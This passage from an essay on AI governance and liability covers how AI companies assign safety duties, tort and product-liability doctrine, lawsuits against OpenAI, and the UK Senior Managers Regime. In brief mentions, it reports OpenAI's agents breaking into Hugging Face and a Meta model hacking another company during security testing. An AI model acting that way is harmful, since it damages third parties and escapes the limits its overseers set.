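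The example about incentives addresses a problem that new job titles don't solve. If Larkfield pays its product managers only for launches, appointing a chief risk officer won't make them more willing to report bad test results. Larkfield could make part of their bonus depend on whether the test evidence was complete.

Other signs are easier to count but harder to interpret. If nobody at Larkfield used the reporting channel for a year, staff may have had nothing to report or been afraid to use it. An anonymous survey could help show which. A company need not show all seven signs, and one that set out to do so could produce several of them with an annual email and a speech by the chief executive.

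### A legal entity or representative

Large AI companies consist of many legal entities, and a regulator needs to know which of them must answer its questions. Under the amended RAISE Act, large developers must file a statement with the new office listing their business names, addresses, certain major owners and a point of contact for government inquiries. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The office's public list of developers will leave out the contact details.

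A point of contact is a much weaker requirement than the senior personnel in the original act. The contact must pass on the state's letters but need not have any part in the decisions those letters are about.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires foreign companies above certain thresholds to appoint a representative in the country and tell the science ministry who it is. The representative's duties include submitting the results of required safety measures. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out these duties, the violation counts as the company's own.

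The EU AI Act also requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and it gives that representative some independence. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and immediately tell the EU's AI Office why, which few employees are legally required to do. However, the representative can only act on what the provider reveals, and may know little about how the model was tested.

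### How OpenAI divides the duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both California and the EU. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code. OpenAI Ireland Limited's board oversees the risks for EU purposes.

Each regulator can see from this which company to write to, but the framework does not name the person inside those companies who must keep a given risk, such as cyber risk, within limits. It does list who may propose changes to the framework: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's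 board.

OpenAI's framework refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for decisions about release, so the chief executive may own every risk by default. The Code suggests that executives and managers below the chief executive each own part of the risk. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted framework that explains how they allocate responsibility, and OpenAI may have named such owners there.

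The Code's model arrangement gives oversight to a board committee or a suitable independent body so that somebody can question the executives. OpenAI develops its models mainly in the United States, and the framework does not explain what the directors on the Irish board could do if they disagreed with a release. As directors of the EU provider, they might refuse to place the model on the European market, but whether they could in practice depends on who appoints them, what they see before launch and whether the parent company can replace them. The Foundation's committee has clearer powers, including the power to halt a release, but the framework does not give it the EU oversight role.

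### The Midas Project's accusation

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of withholding promised risk assessments and alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini identifies three releases since the framework came out in May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The framework describes tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but OpenAI had published no tier for any of these models.

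OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the law. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

The wording of OpenAI's framework gives the company a partial defence. OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and the framework sets no numbered tiers for a fourth category, harmful manipulation. Most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory, except those related to AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework covers. Missing tier numbers alone might not be a violation.

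The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to defend. OpenAI's framework says the company currently estimates how severe and how likely such harm would be. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, and the results. If OpenAI made the estimate for Astra, it should have published a summary, and if it did not make one, it seems to have departed from its framework. The company could answer that its tests of self-improvement were the assessment, but it would have to explain why they were enough for a model it released less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

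The framework also doesn't identify who assigns a tier. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group does this, and its ratings did appear. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether someone failed to assign the newer tiers or whether the company never gave anyone the task.

If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Only the attorney general, not the Midas Project, can bring the case. OpenAI also disputed the group's earlier allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Neither accusation seems to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

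California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but its title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims in California can rest on breaches of other laws, so the title page alone does not rule out a claim based on SB 53. According to Barmann, OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

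The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation it controls. The state has not named OpenAI OpCo LLC, which the framework makes responsible for complying with SB 53, but has kept the option of adding defendants. OpenAI can choose which of its companies handles a duty, but that choice does not determine which one the state will sue.

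## How the assignment of duties affects the company's liability

A company cannot escape liability by assigning a task to a particular employee. In most legal systems, an employer is liable for harm that its staff wrongfully cause in the course of their work, usually even if they disobeyed an instruction. This is called vicarious liability. Larkfield's matrix makes the head of product accountable for releasing Tern, its model for questions about medicines, but the customer who took an overdose can still sue Larkfield, and the company cannot use the matrix as a defence.

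A company isn't always liable for harm caused by the people who work for it. Under German law, an employer can defeat some claims by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, although it may then face a claim for organising its work badly. Companies also generally aren't liable for the negligence of independent contractors, unless the company controlled the work or the work was unusually dangerous.

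The rule on contractors matters because AI companies hire outsiders to run tests. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes how one of Meta's models hacked another company during security testing by a startup called Irregular. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let the model reach the internet. If Meta's own staff had carelessly made such a mistake, Meta would normally be liable. Because a contractor ran the test, Meta could try to blame Irregular, and the hacked company could reply that Meta supplied the model and should have checked where it would run.

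Assigning duties rarely moves liability out of the company, but it affects how easily someone can prove a claim against it. It influences what a court treats the company as knowing, whether the company took reasonable care, and what evidence exists.

### What the company knew

American courts generally treat an employee's knowledge as the company's if it is material to that employee's duties, so the way a company assigns duties partly determines what it is legally considered to know. Because Larkfield's tester had the job of finding dangerous answers, her report of four bad conversations probably counts as Larkfield's knowledge, even if nobody opened the folder. A complaint overheard by a cook in the canteen probably would not count, because it has nothing to do with the cook's duties.

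Giving staff narrow duties may not protect a company from liability, because negligence also covers what the company should have known. If nobody at Larkfield has to read injury reports, nobody's knowledge of them counts, but the customer could still argue that any careful seller of medical advice would have someone read them. A jury might judge Larkfield even more harshly on that claim than on one based on what it knew.

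Courts disagree about whether to add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court accepted that a bank knew the sum of what its staff knew, but many judges since have refused to find a guilty intention by combining the knowledge of employees who individually had none. At Larkfield, the testers knew about the four conversations, the monitoring team had 31 complaints, and the engineer knew that the filter was off, but a person would have needed all three facts to see how dangerous Tern was that weekend.

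Seniority matters most for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish a defendant. In California, an employer generally owes them only if an officer, director or "managing agent" took part in the misconduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. A managing agent is someone with real discretion over company policy. Larkfield might owe only compensation if its product manager recklessly ignored the test results, but it could owe far more if its chief executive did so.

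This rule probably helps explain why plaintiffs try to trace decisions to top executives. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, which Bond reported, the plaintiffs allege that Sam Altman ratified the decision not to call the police. His alleged role could increase what OpenAI has to pay, apart from any claim against him personally.

### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of preventing it (*B*). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*.

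Suppose Larkfield is about to launch a version of Tern for every hospital in a large country. Another month of testing would cost it $5 million. Its testers estimate a 0.5% chance that the model has a fault that would cause $2 billion of harm. The expected loss is 0.005 × $2 billion, or $10 million, twice the cost of waiting, so Larkfield should delay.

That conclusion assumes that Larkfield would certainly find and fix the fault in the extra month. If the chance were only 40%, the delay would prevent $4 million of expected harm at a cost of $5 million, and launching on time would pass the test. The delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least half the risk. Testers should therefore estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk, as well as how dangerous the model is. The burden can also include benefits that patients lose while they wait, which may be large for a useful medical product.

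Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually ask them what a reasonable person or company would have done, and nobody can measure a 0.5% chance of an unprecedented failure very accurately. The formula is most useful for showing which facts matter. Here the break-even probability is 0.25%, so a dispute over whether the risk was 0.1% or 0.5% could decide the case, and a record of who received the testers' estimate would be important evidence.

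| What the record shows | What the injured person can argue | What Larkfield can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody estimated the risk | A careful company would have tested | The fault was too unlikely to look for |
| The testers wrote 0.5%, and nobody read it | Larkfield knew, and had no working way to pass on a warning | The estimate was preliminary |
| The head of product read it and launched without replying | Larkfield knowingly accepted an unreasonable risk | The estimate was wrong, or delay would not have helped |
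| The head of product read it, ordered more tests and launched after good results | The tests were inadequate | Larkfield took the warning seriously and acted on it |

In the last two rows the same manager receives the same warning, but only her recorded response gives Larkfield much of a defence. A company's knowledge of a danger can count heavily against it in court. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank of its Pinto car, after evidence that managers had gone ahead with the design despite poor crash-test results.

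Following common practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee that it will win. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry did without them. An AI company could likewise be found liable even if its safety arrangements were at least as good as its rivals'.

Official guidance may raise the standard a company is held to. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission department in charge of digital policy, interprets the Code's rules on responsibility. It compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist. The report does not create a duty to pay damages, but a claimant's lawyer could reasonably ask why a company had not followed much of the checklist.

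### Defective products

In a strict product liability claim, the court asks whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Larkfield could therefore have to pay for harm caused by a dangerous answer from Tern, even if it had an excellent matrix, a diligent head of testing and a prompt on-call engineer.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this approach to software. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. Frequent updates could lead to arguments about when a model counts as a new product.

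Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI after the July breach. Individuals can recover losses from death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all.

Three parts of the directive make a company's internal records more important, even though nobody has to prove who was at fault.

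A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot do so if the cause was software, a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and this was within its control. The directive treats a manufacturer as having control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. Larkfield could not use this defence when its own update disabled Tern's filter weeks after release. The company's liability therefore grows when monitoring staff spot a fault and nobody fixes it.

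**Disclosure of evidence.** A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Larkfield might have to produce the four conversations, the reruns and the complaints, so someone at the company must know where they are.

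The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence when ordered to, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but this is hard without good records.

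A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. This defence depends on what could have been discovered, not on what any particular employee knew. Member states may disallow it in some circumstances. Larkfield could not plausibly use it, because its own tester had found the fault.

A claim based on carelessness remains harder in Europe. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove causation in such cases, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In Jahangir's podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new law. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers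 were still divided in late October. For now, a business harmed by someone else's AI agent must mostly rely on national law.

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. A federal court in Florida allowed strict liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI in a mother's lawsuit concerning her 14-year-old son, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about ideas or expression, so under this approach a missing safeguard can be a defect even if the words of a reply cannot.

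### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company can also be liable for what it says about its safety work. Under US federal law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. It has used the rule since the 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

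Suppose Larkfield's website promises that "a specialist reviews every reported wrong dose within a day". The marketing team wrote this in good faith, but Larkfield never gave anyone the job. The promise was false from the day it was published, as the 31 unread complaints show. If Larkfield had employed such a specialist and later abolished the post, the promise would have become false at that point. Someone should check that every public safety promise has a person responsible for keeping it, and check again whenever duties change.

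A company that breaks a promise has not necessarily deceived anyone. It may have sincerely planned something and later changed its mind, and courts often dismiss vague boasts such as "we take safety seriously" as mere sales talk. Probably few consumers read a safety framework before opening a chatbot, and parents are more likely to rely on an age rating. Deception law, like the penalties in California's SB 53 for developers that break their own frameworks, gives companies some reason to promise little, although staying silent about a known danger can also mislead consumers.

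State attorneys general are now testing these claims against OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and a federal judge returned the case to Florida's courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In the complaint, Florida's attorney general alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies.

Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. They cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

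The pledge on computing power is an example of a promise that needed someone responsible for keeping it. Someone had to reserve the computers, and someone else could presumably reassign them. The pledge may be a weaker basis for a consumer claim than the age ratings, because few people choose a chatbot for its maker's research budget. But it could still support the states' argument that OpenAI's public image differed from its practice.

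### Lawsuits about testing and monitoring

The most closely watched private lawsuit is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* contains detailed allegations about monitoring and testing.

The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and never stopped a conversation. Whether these flags count as the company's knowledge is unsettled, because the usual rule concerns what employees know and it is unclear whether anyone read them. The family's case need not depend on the answer, because people at OpenAI chose what happened to a flag, and the family argues that the company could have sent these to a human reviewer or ended the conversations. The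 complaint also states that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI could cite this score as evidence that it had no warning at that moment, and the family could cite it as evidence that the detector was poor.

On testing, the complaint relies on reports that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety work on GPT-4o into one week, to launch the model a day before a Google event in May 2024. It alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from another case, repeats the allegation.

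The family also cites figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in 2025. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a self-harm test that apparently used single questions, but 73.5% on a later test with longer conversations. If longer tests were feasible in 2024, they would probably have cost little compared with the harm they might have prevented, which would support a finding of negligence under the Hand formula. OpenAI could respond that the later test did not yet exist.

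OpenAI's defence is mainly about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. If a jury accepts this, proof that Altman overruled the testers might not be enough. The family would still have to show that a longer review or a human reader would probably have made a difference.

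Other suits involve different kinds of warning.

| Case | Who allegedly knew | Decision in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | Automated detectors | Not interrupting the conversations |
| Stalking victim in California | A human safety team | Restoring a banned account |
| Tumbler Ridge | Investigators, then more senior people | Not telling the police |
| Florida State University shooting | OpenAI says it could not have known | Not giving a warning |

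The stalking case may offer the simplest evidence of knowledge. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI closed a man's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team reviewed it the next day and restored it, although his chats named people he was targeting. If this is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that the warning never reached a person.

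Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claim in the Florida State University case. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The duty argument matters because a company can know of a danger and still have no legal duty to a stranger whom a user attacks. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime.

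None of these claims seems to have produced a final ruling on the merits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in January a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases, including *Raine*, to be handled together. Bernard and Hendrix describe four more suits from October that are likely to join them. A separate wrongful death case is going ahead in federal court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts have not yet adopted a general theory of duty or defect for AI.

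In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict may encourage the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, because a chatbot that keeps a distressed teenager talking is fairly similar to those features. OpenAI will argue, though, that causation differs from person to person.

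### Government investigations

Investigators can demand internal documents before anyone proves a claim. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC has subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wants records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Such records could show whether the companies' public statements matched what their staff knew.

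Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face breach by a US Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California has since sued. Bond reports that Florida's attorney general is also running a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting.

Investigators who follow the Princeton group's advice to start with management's decisions will want to know who could have stopped the tests. If the company had clearly assigned that responsibility, their work would go faster, and the case against the company might too.

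### Do written records do more harm than good?

Company lawyers sometimes advise staff to be careful about what they put in writing because, as the Pinto case shows, internal documents can be used against the company in court. If a tester's email predicts an accident, someone who later has one can use the email as evidence, and a company that documents every doubt will produce more of this evidence. If each written warning increases the company's legal risk, managers may quietly teach staff to raise concerns by phone.

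The law does more to discourage companies from hiding evidence than from failing to create it. If a company destroys documents that it should have kept for a lawsuit, an American judge may tell the jury to infer that they were unfavourable. For electronic records, federal courts generally require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Under the new EU directive, courts presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose evidence, but this covers only evidence at the company's disposal. Neither rule directly punishes Larkfield for failing to record a warning.

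Legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential, gives a company only limited protection. Larkfield could ask its general counsel how a court might view the four conversations, and could normally keep her advice confidential. It could not hide the conversations by copying her into an email, because privilege does not protect the underlying facts. In EU competition investigations, the Commission does not recognise privilege for communications with in-house lawyers. Sending every warning through the legal department would also keep those warnings from engineers who might fix the fault.

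Safe harbours are more promising. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and a prompt report can spare them a penalty for an unintentional violation. US federal courts also generally bar claimants from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. The EU directive protects companies less, because judges must consider recalls and similar safety measures when deciding whether a product was defective. Lawmakers could protect confidential reports of AI near misses but still give claimants access to the original test results, since injured people would have little evidence without those results.

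Even without such a law, avoiding records protects a company less than it seems to. Much of *Raine*'s account of rushed testing comes from press reports and former employees, who can describe a meeting whether or not anyone took minutes. If OpenAI did test GPT-4o properly, detailed records would be its best evidence against that account. The most damaging document for Larkfield would be a safety warning that nobody answered, so it should require whoever receives a warning to reply in writing within a few days, stating what they decided and why, and it should keep the two documents together. The reply would help Larkfield show that a decision was good, though it would not protect the company if the decision was bad.

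### Contracts between providers and deployers

A provider and a deployer can agree on who bears a loss, but they can't use that agreement against an injured person who had no part in it. The EU directive also bars any contract term that limits a company's liability to the injured person under the directive, including a term in the product's terms of use.

Suppose the pharmacy chain sells Tern's advice under its own brand. The directive then treats the pharmacy as a manufacturer alongside Larkfield, and a customer with €2 million of losses can claim the full amount from either. Their contract caps what Larkfield owes the pharmacy at €500,000. If the customer sues the pharmacy, the pharmacy pays €2 million, recovers €500,000 and bears the other €1.5 million, provided national law allows the cap. If the customer sues Larkfield instead, Larkfield pays the €2 million despite the cap and must seek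 a contribution from the pharmacy under national law or another clause. The split could therefore depend on which company the customer sues. A better contract would fix each company's share regardless of which paid first.

The companies should tie each one's share of a loss to its duties. The pharmacy might bear more of the loss if it failed to report an injury within 24 hours, and Larkfield might bear more if it received the report and left the filter broken. Each would then have a financial reason to do its part, and the records of who told whom would settle much of any dispute over who pays. Without such terms, the company with the better lawyers may push the risk onto the other.

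Contracts matter even more when an AI system causes purely financial losses, because the directive does not cover them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan has the client bear losses from its AI agent. A client who accepts such terms has a strong reason to ask who at the bank can stop the agent, and how quickly.

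## When individual executives answer personally

A company's fine or settlement comes mostly out of its shareholders' money, and the manager who made the decision may have left years earlier with a bonus. Some laws therefore make a named person answer too. In Britain, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis of 2007–08 by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's view that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.)

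### Four industries that name someone

The commission's report led to the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and reached most other financial firms by the end of 2019. European laws on medical devices, medicines and airlines also give safety duties to a named person.

| Role | Qualifications | Powers | Protection | Personal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager, UK finance | Fit and proper, in the regulators' judgement | Those of the post, as listed in a written statement | The regulator must prove a failure to take reasonable steps | Fine, public censure or ban; prison for recklessly causing a bank to fail |
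| Person responsible for device compliance, EU | A relevant degree and a year's experience, or four years' experience | Must ensure that checks and reports happen, with no stated veto | The company may not disadvantage them for doing the job | Left to national law |
| Qualified person for drug safety, EU | Knowledge of drug safety, with a doctor's help if not medically trained | Enough authority to influence the company's safety system | No specific rule against retaliation | Left to national law; EU fines fall on the company |
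| Accountable manager of an airline, EU | No set degree | Authority to fund and carry out whatever the rules require | No specific rule against dismissal | Left to national law; the airline can lose its certificate |

A bank's senior managers include its chief executive, its heads of finance and operations, and the directors who chair the board and its main committees. The regulators approve them, and each has a statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of its management structure. If a payment system fails, the regulators can look up who was in charge of technology instead of relying on what managers say afterwards.

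The qualified person for drug safety has to live and work in the EU and be reachable at any hour. An airline's accountable manager is usually the chief executive, who may know little about engines and so appoints specialists to run maintenance, training and flight operations. The specialists know what is wrong, and the accountable manager can pay to fix it. Larkfield, the invented company whose model Tern answers questions about medicines, would need both specialists and an executive who controls the budget, because a compliance specialist without a budget could report a problem with the filter but not pay to fix it.

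### The "reasonable steps" test

A senior manager is liable for a firm's breach of a rule only if the regulator shows that the breach occurred, that the manager was responsible for the relevant part of the business at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The regulators originally wanted managers to prove their innocence but dropped the idea before the regime began, according to Allen & Overy's *A slow start to enforcement activity under the UK SMCR*.

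If this test applied to Larkfield's head of product, she would have to show that she had asked how many conversations the engineers reran with the filter on, received a sensible answer, and arranged for someone to watch the filter after release, none of which she did. She would not have to show that she had prevented the overdose.

The closest real case is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB, whom the PRA fined £81,620 in 2023. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances that the system was ready without doing enough to check them. A manager who buys an AI model and accepts the developer's safety report without question could be in a similar position. UK rules bar firms from paying such a fine for the manager or insuring against it.

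### Does naming people work?

The PRA's evaluation is the most thorough official attempt to answer this. PRA staff surveyed senior managers, the PRA's own supervisors and a sample of 140 firms, interviewed practitioners, and reviewed regulatory data. About 95% of the firms said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour, and 94% of senior managers had noticed positive changes. The regime's effect on pay was unclear.

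Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered fewer than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. But 140 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500, and the larger problem is that firms were telling their supervisor whether its rules were working. They also reported on behaviour, and nobody compared the number of failures before and after the regime began.

An earlier review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, has similar limits. Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019) describes interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms. Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report* adds that the FCA did not check the interviewees' answers against documents, but found the answers very consistent. An industry survey described in UK Finance's *SMCR* found that senior managers understood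 how they could be held to account. Some respondents complained that the regime was too complex and had made people concentrate on recording their decisions.

Penalties are rare. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request, gives figures for investigations of senior managers under the regime from 2022 until partway through 2024. The FCA opened 24 investigations and closed 32. Of those closed, two ended in a fine or public censure, 28 ended with no formal action, and in the other two the FCA dropped the alleged breaches of the regime during the investigation. At the end of March 2024, another 23 were still open, out of 336 open investigations into individuals of all kinds, according to HSF Kramer (2024).

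Of those 23 cases, seven were mainly about honesty, integrity or reputation, and only three were mainly about "senior manager failings". Bad supervision is harder to prove than lying, but it is the more likely fault in an AI company.

These counts can't show whether the regime works. There would be few penalties if fear of them made managers more careful, but also if the FCA lacked the staff or evidence to bring cases. The counts also leave out the PRA's own cases, such as Abarca's, and private warnings from supervisors, who use the regime to establish who is responsible for a new risk. A better test would compare how failures at banks and insurers changed during the almost three years when the full regime covered banks but not insurers, although the two industries differ in many other ways.

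The UK government nevertheless plans to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability "robust", according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. The regulators made a first round of changes in April 2026, most of which took effect on 24 April, according to the FCA's *PS26/6*. A bill introduced in May would repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and let firms notify the FCA of some appointments instead of seeking approval first. It was still before Parliament when Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) came out in July. Regulators could still require the statements through their own rules, but the regime would lose much of its usefulness if they let the statements become vaguer.

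### AI in British finance

Britain has so far applied the regime to AI without creating a new post. In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked whether firms should give a senior manager specific responsibility for AI. Firms replied that existing governance, including the regime, was sufficient, according to the Bank's summary of responses, *FS2/23*.

Without a dedicated post, several managers may answer for the same system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a manager who uses AI in one part of a business is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming the head of technology or risk. But shared responsibility could bring back the problem of two people each relying on the other's signature. A bank should therefore state which manager answers for choosing the model, which for using it, and which for switching it off.

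In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how well senior managers must understand the AI systems they oversee. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry had complained that it was unfair to hold managers accountable for systems they did not fully understand, but that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding.

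*The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, examines how well the regime works as people hand more work to AI. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the first three, a person uses the AI as a tool, works alongside it or makes decisions based on its recommendations, and the regime works well. At the fourth, the AI prepares a decision and a person authorises it, which makes oversight harder. At the fifth, the AI acts within set limits while a person watches. It is still clear which manager is responsible at that level, but the manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

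The review also argues for holding managers personally accountable. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, but this is harder when its managers can lose their own money and careers. The argument applies well beyond banking.

On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in consumer protection, governance and resilience (LawFuel's *Law & AI*, 2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, thought they did little to clarify what the FCA expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Other lawyers expect enforcement to follow, because the FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms (Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*). On 24 November, the FCA added that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for the firm's duties when it uses AI agents (Professional Adviser's *FCA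 warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

This mainly affects banks and other firms that use AI. A company that only develops models is outside the regime, even if many London banks depend on those models.

### Proposals for AI developers

Lawmakers have proposed weaker versions for developers. Scott Wiener's broad California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign a yearly statement to the state. New York's original RAISE Act included a similar requirement.

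Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots, goes further by letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, make a company name a senior manager responsible for its replies to official requests for information. That manager can be prosecuted for failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company from ignoring or misleading Ofcom. A similar rule for AI incidents would discourage incomplete reports like the one Cruise gave after its taxi dragged a pedestrian, but it would not make anyone answer for a bad release.

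### Criminal liability without knowledge

In a few industries, American law applies the unusually strict responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which an executive can be guilty of a crime without taking part in it or knowing about it.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo that repackaged drugs, and some of its shipments were mislabelled or below strength. For reasons nobody has explained, a jury acquitted the company but convicted him. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Congress had put the burden on people with a "responsible share" in the shipment, because customers had no way to protect themselves.

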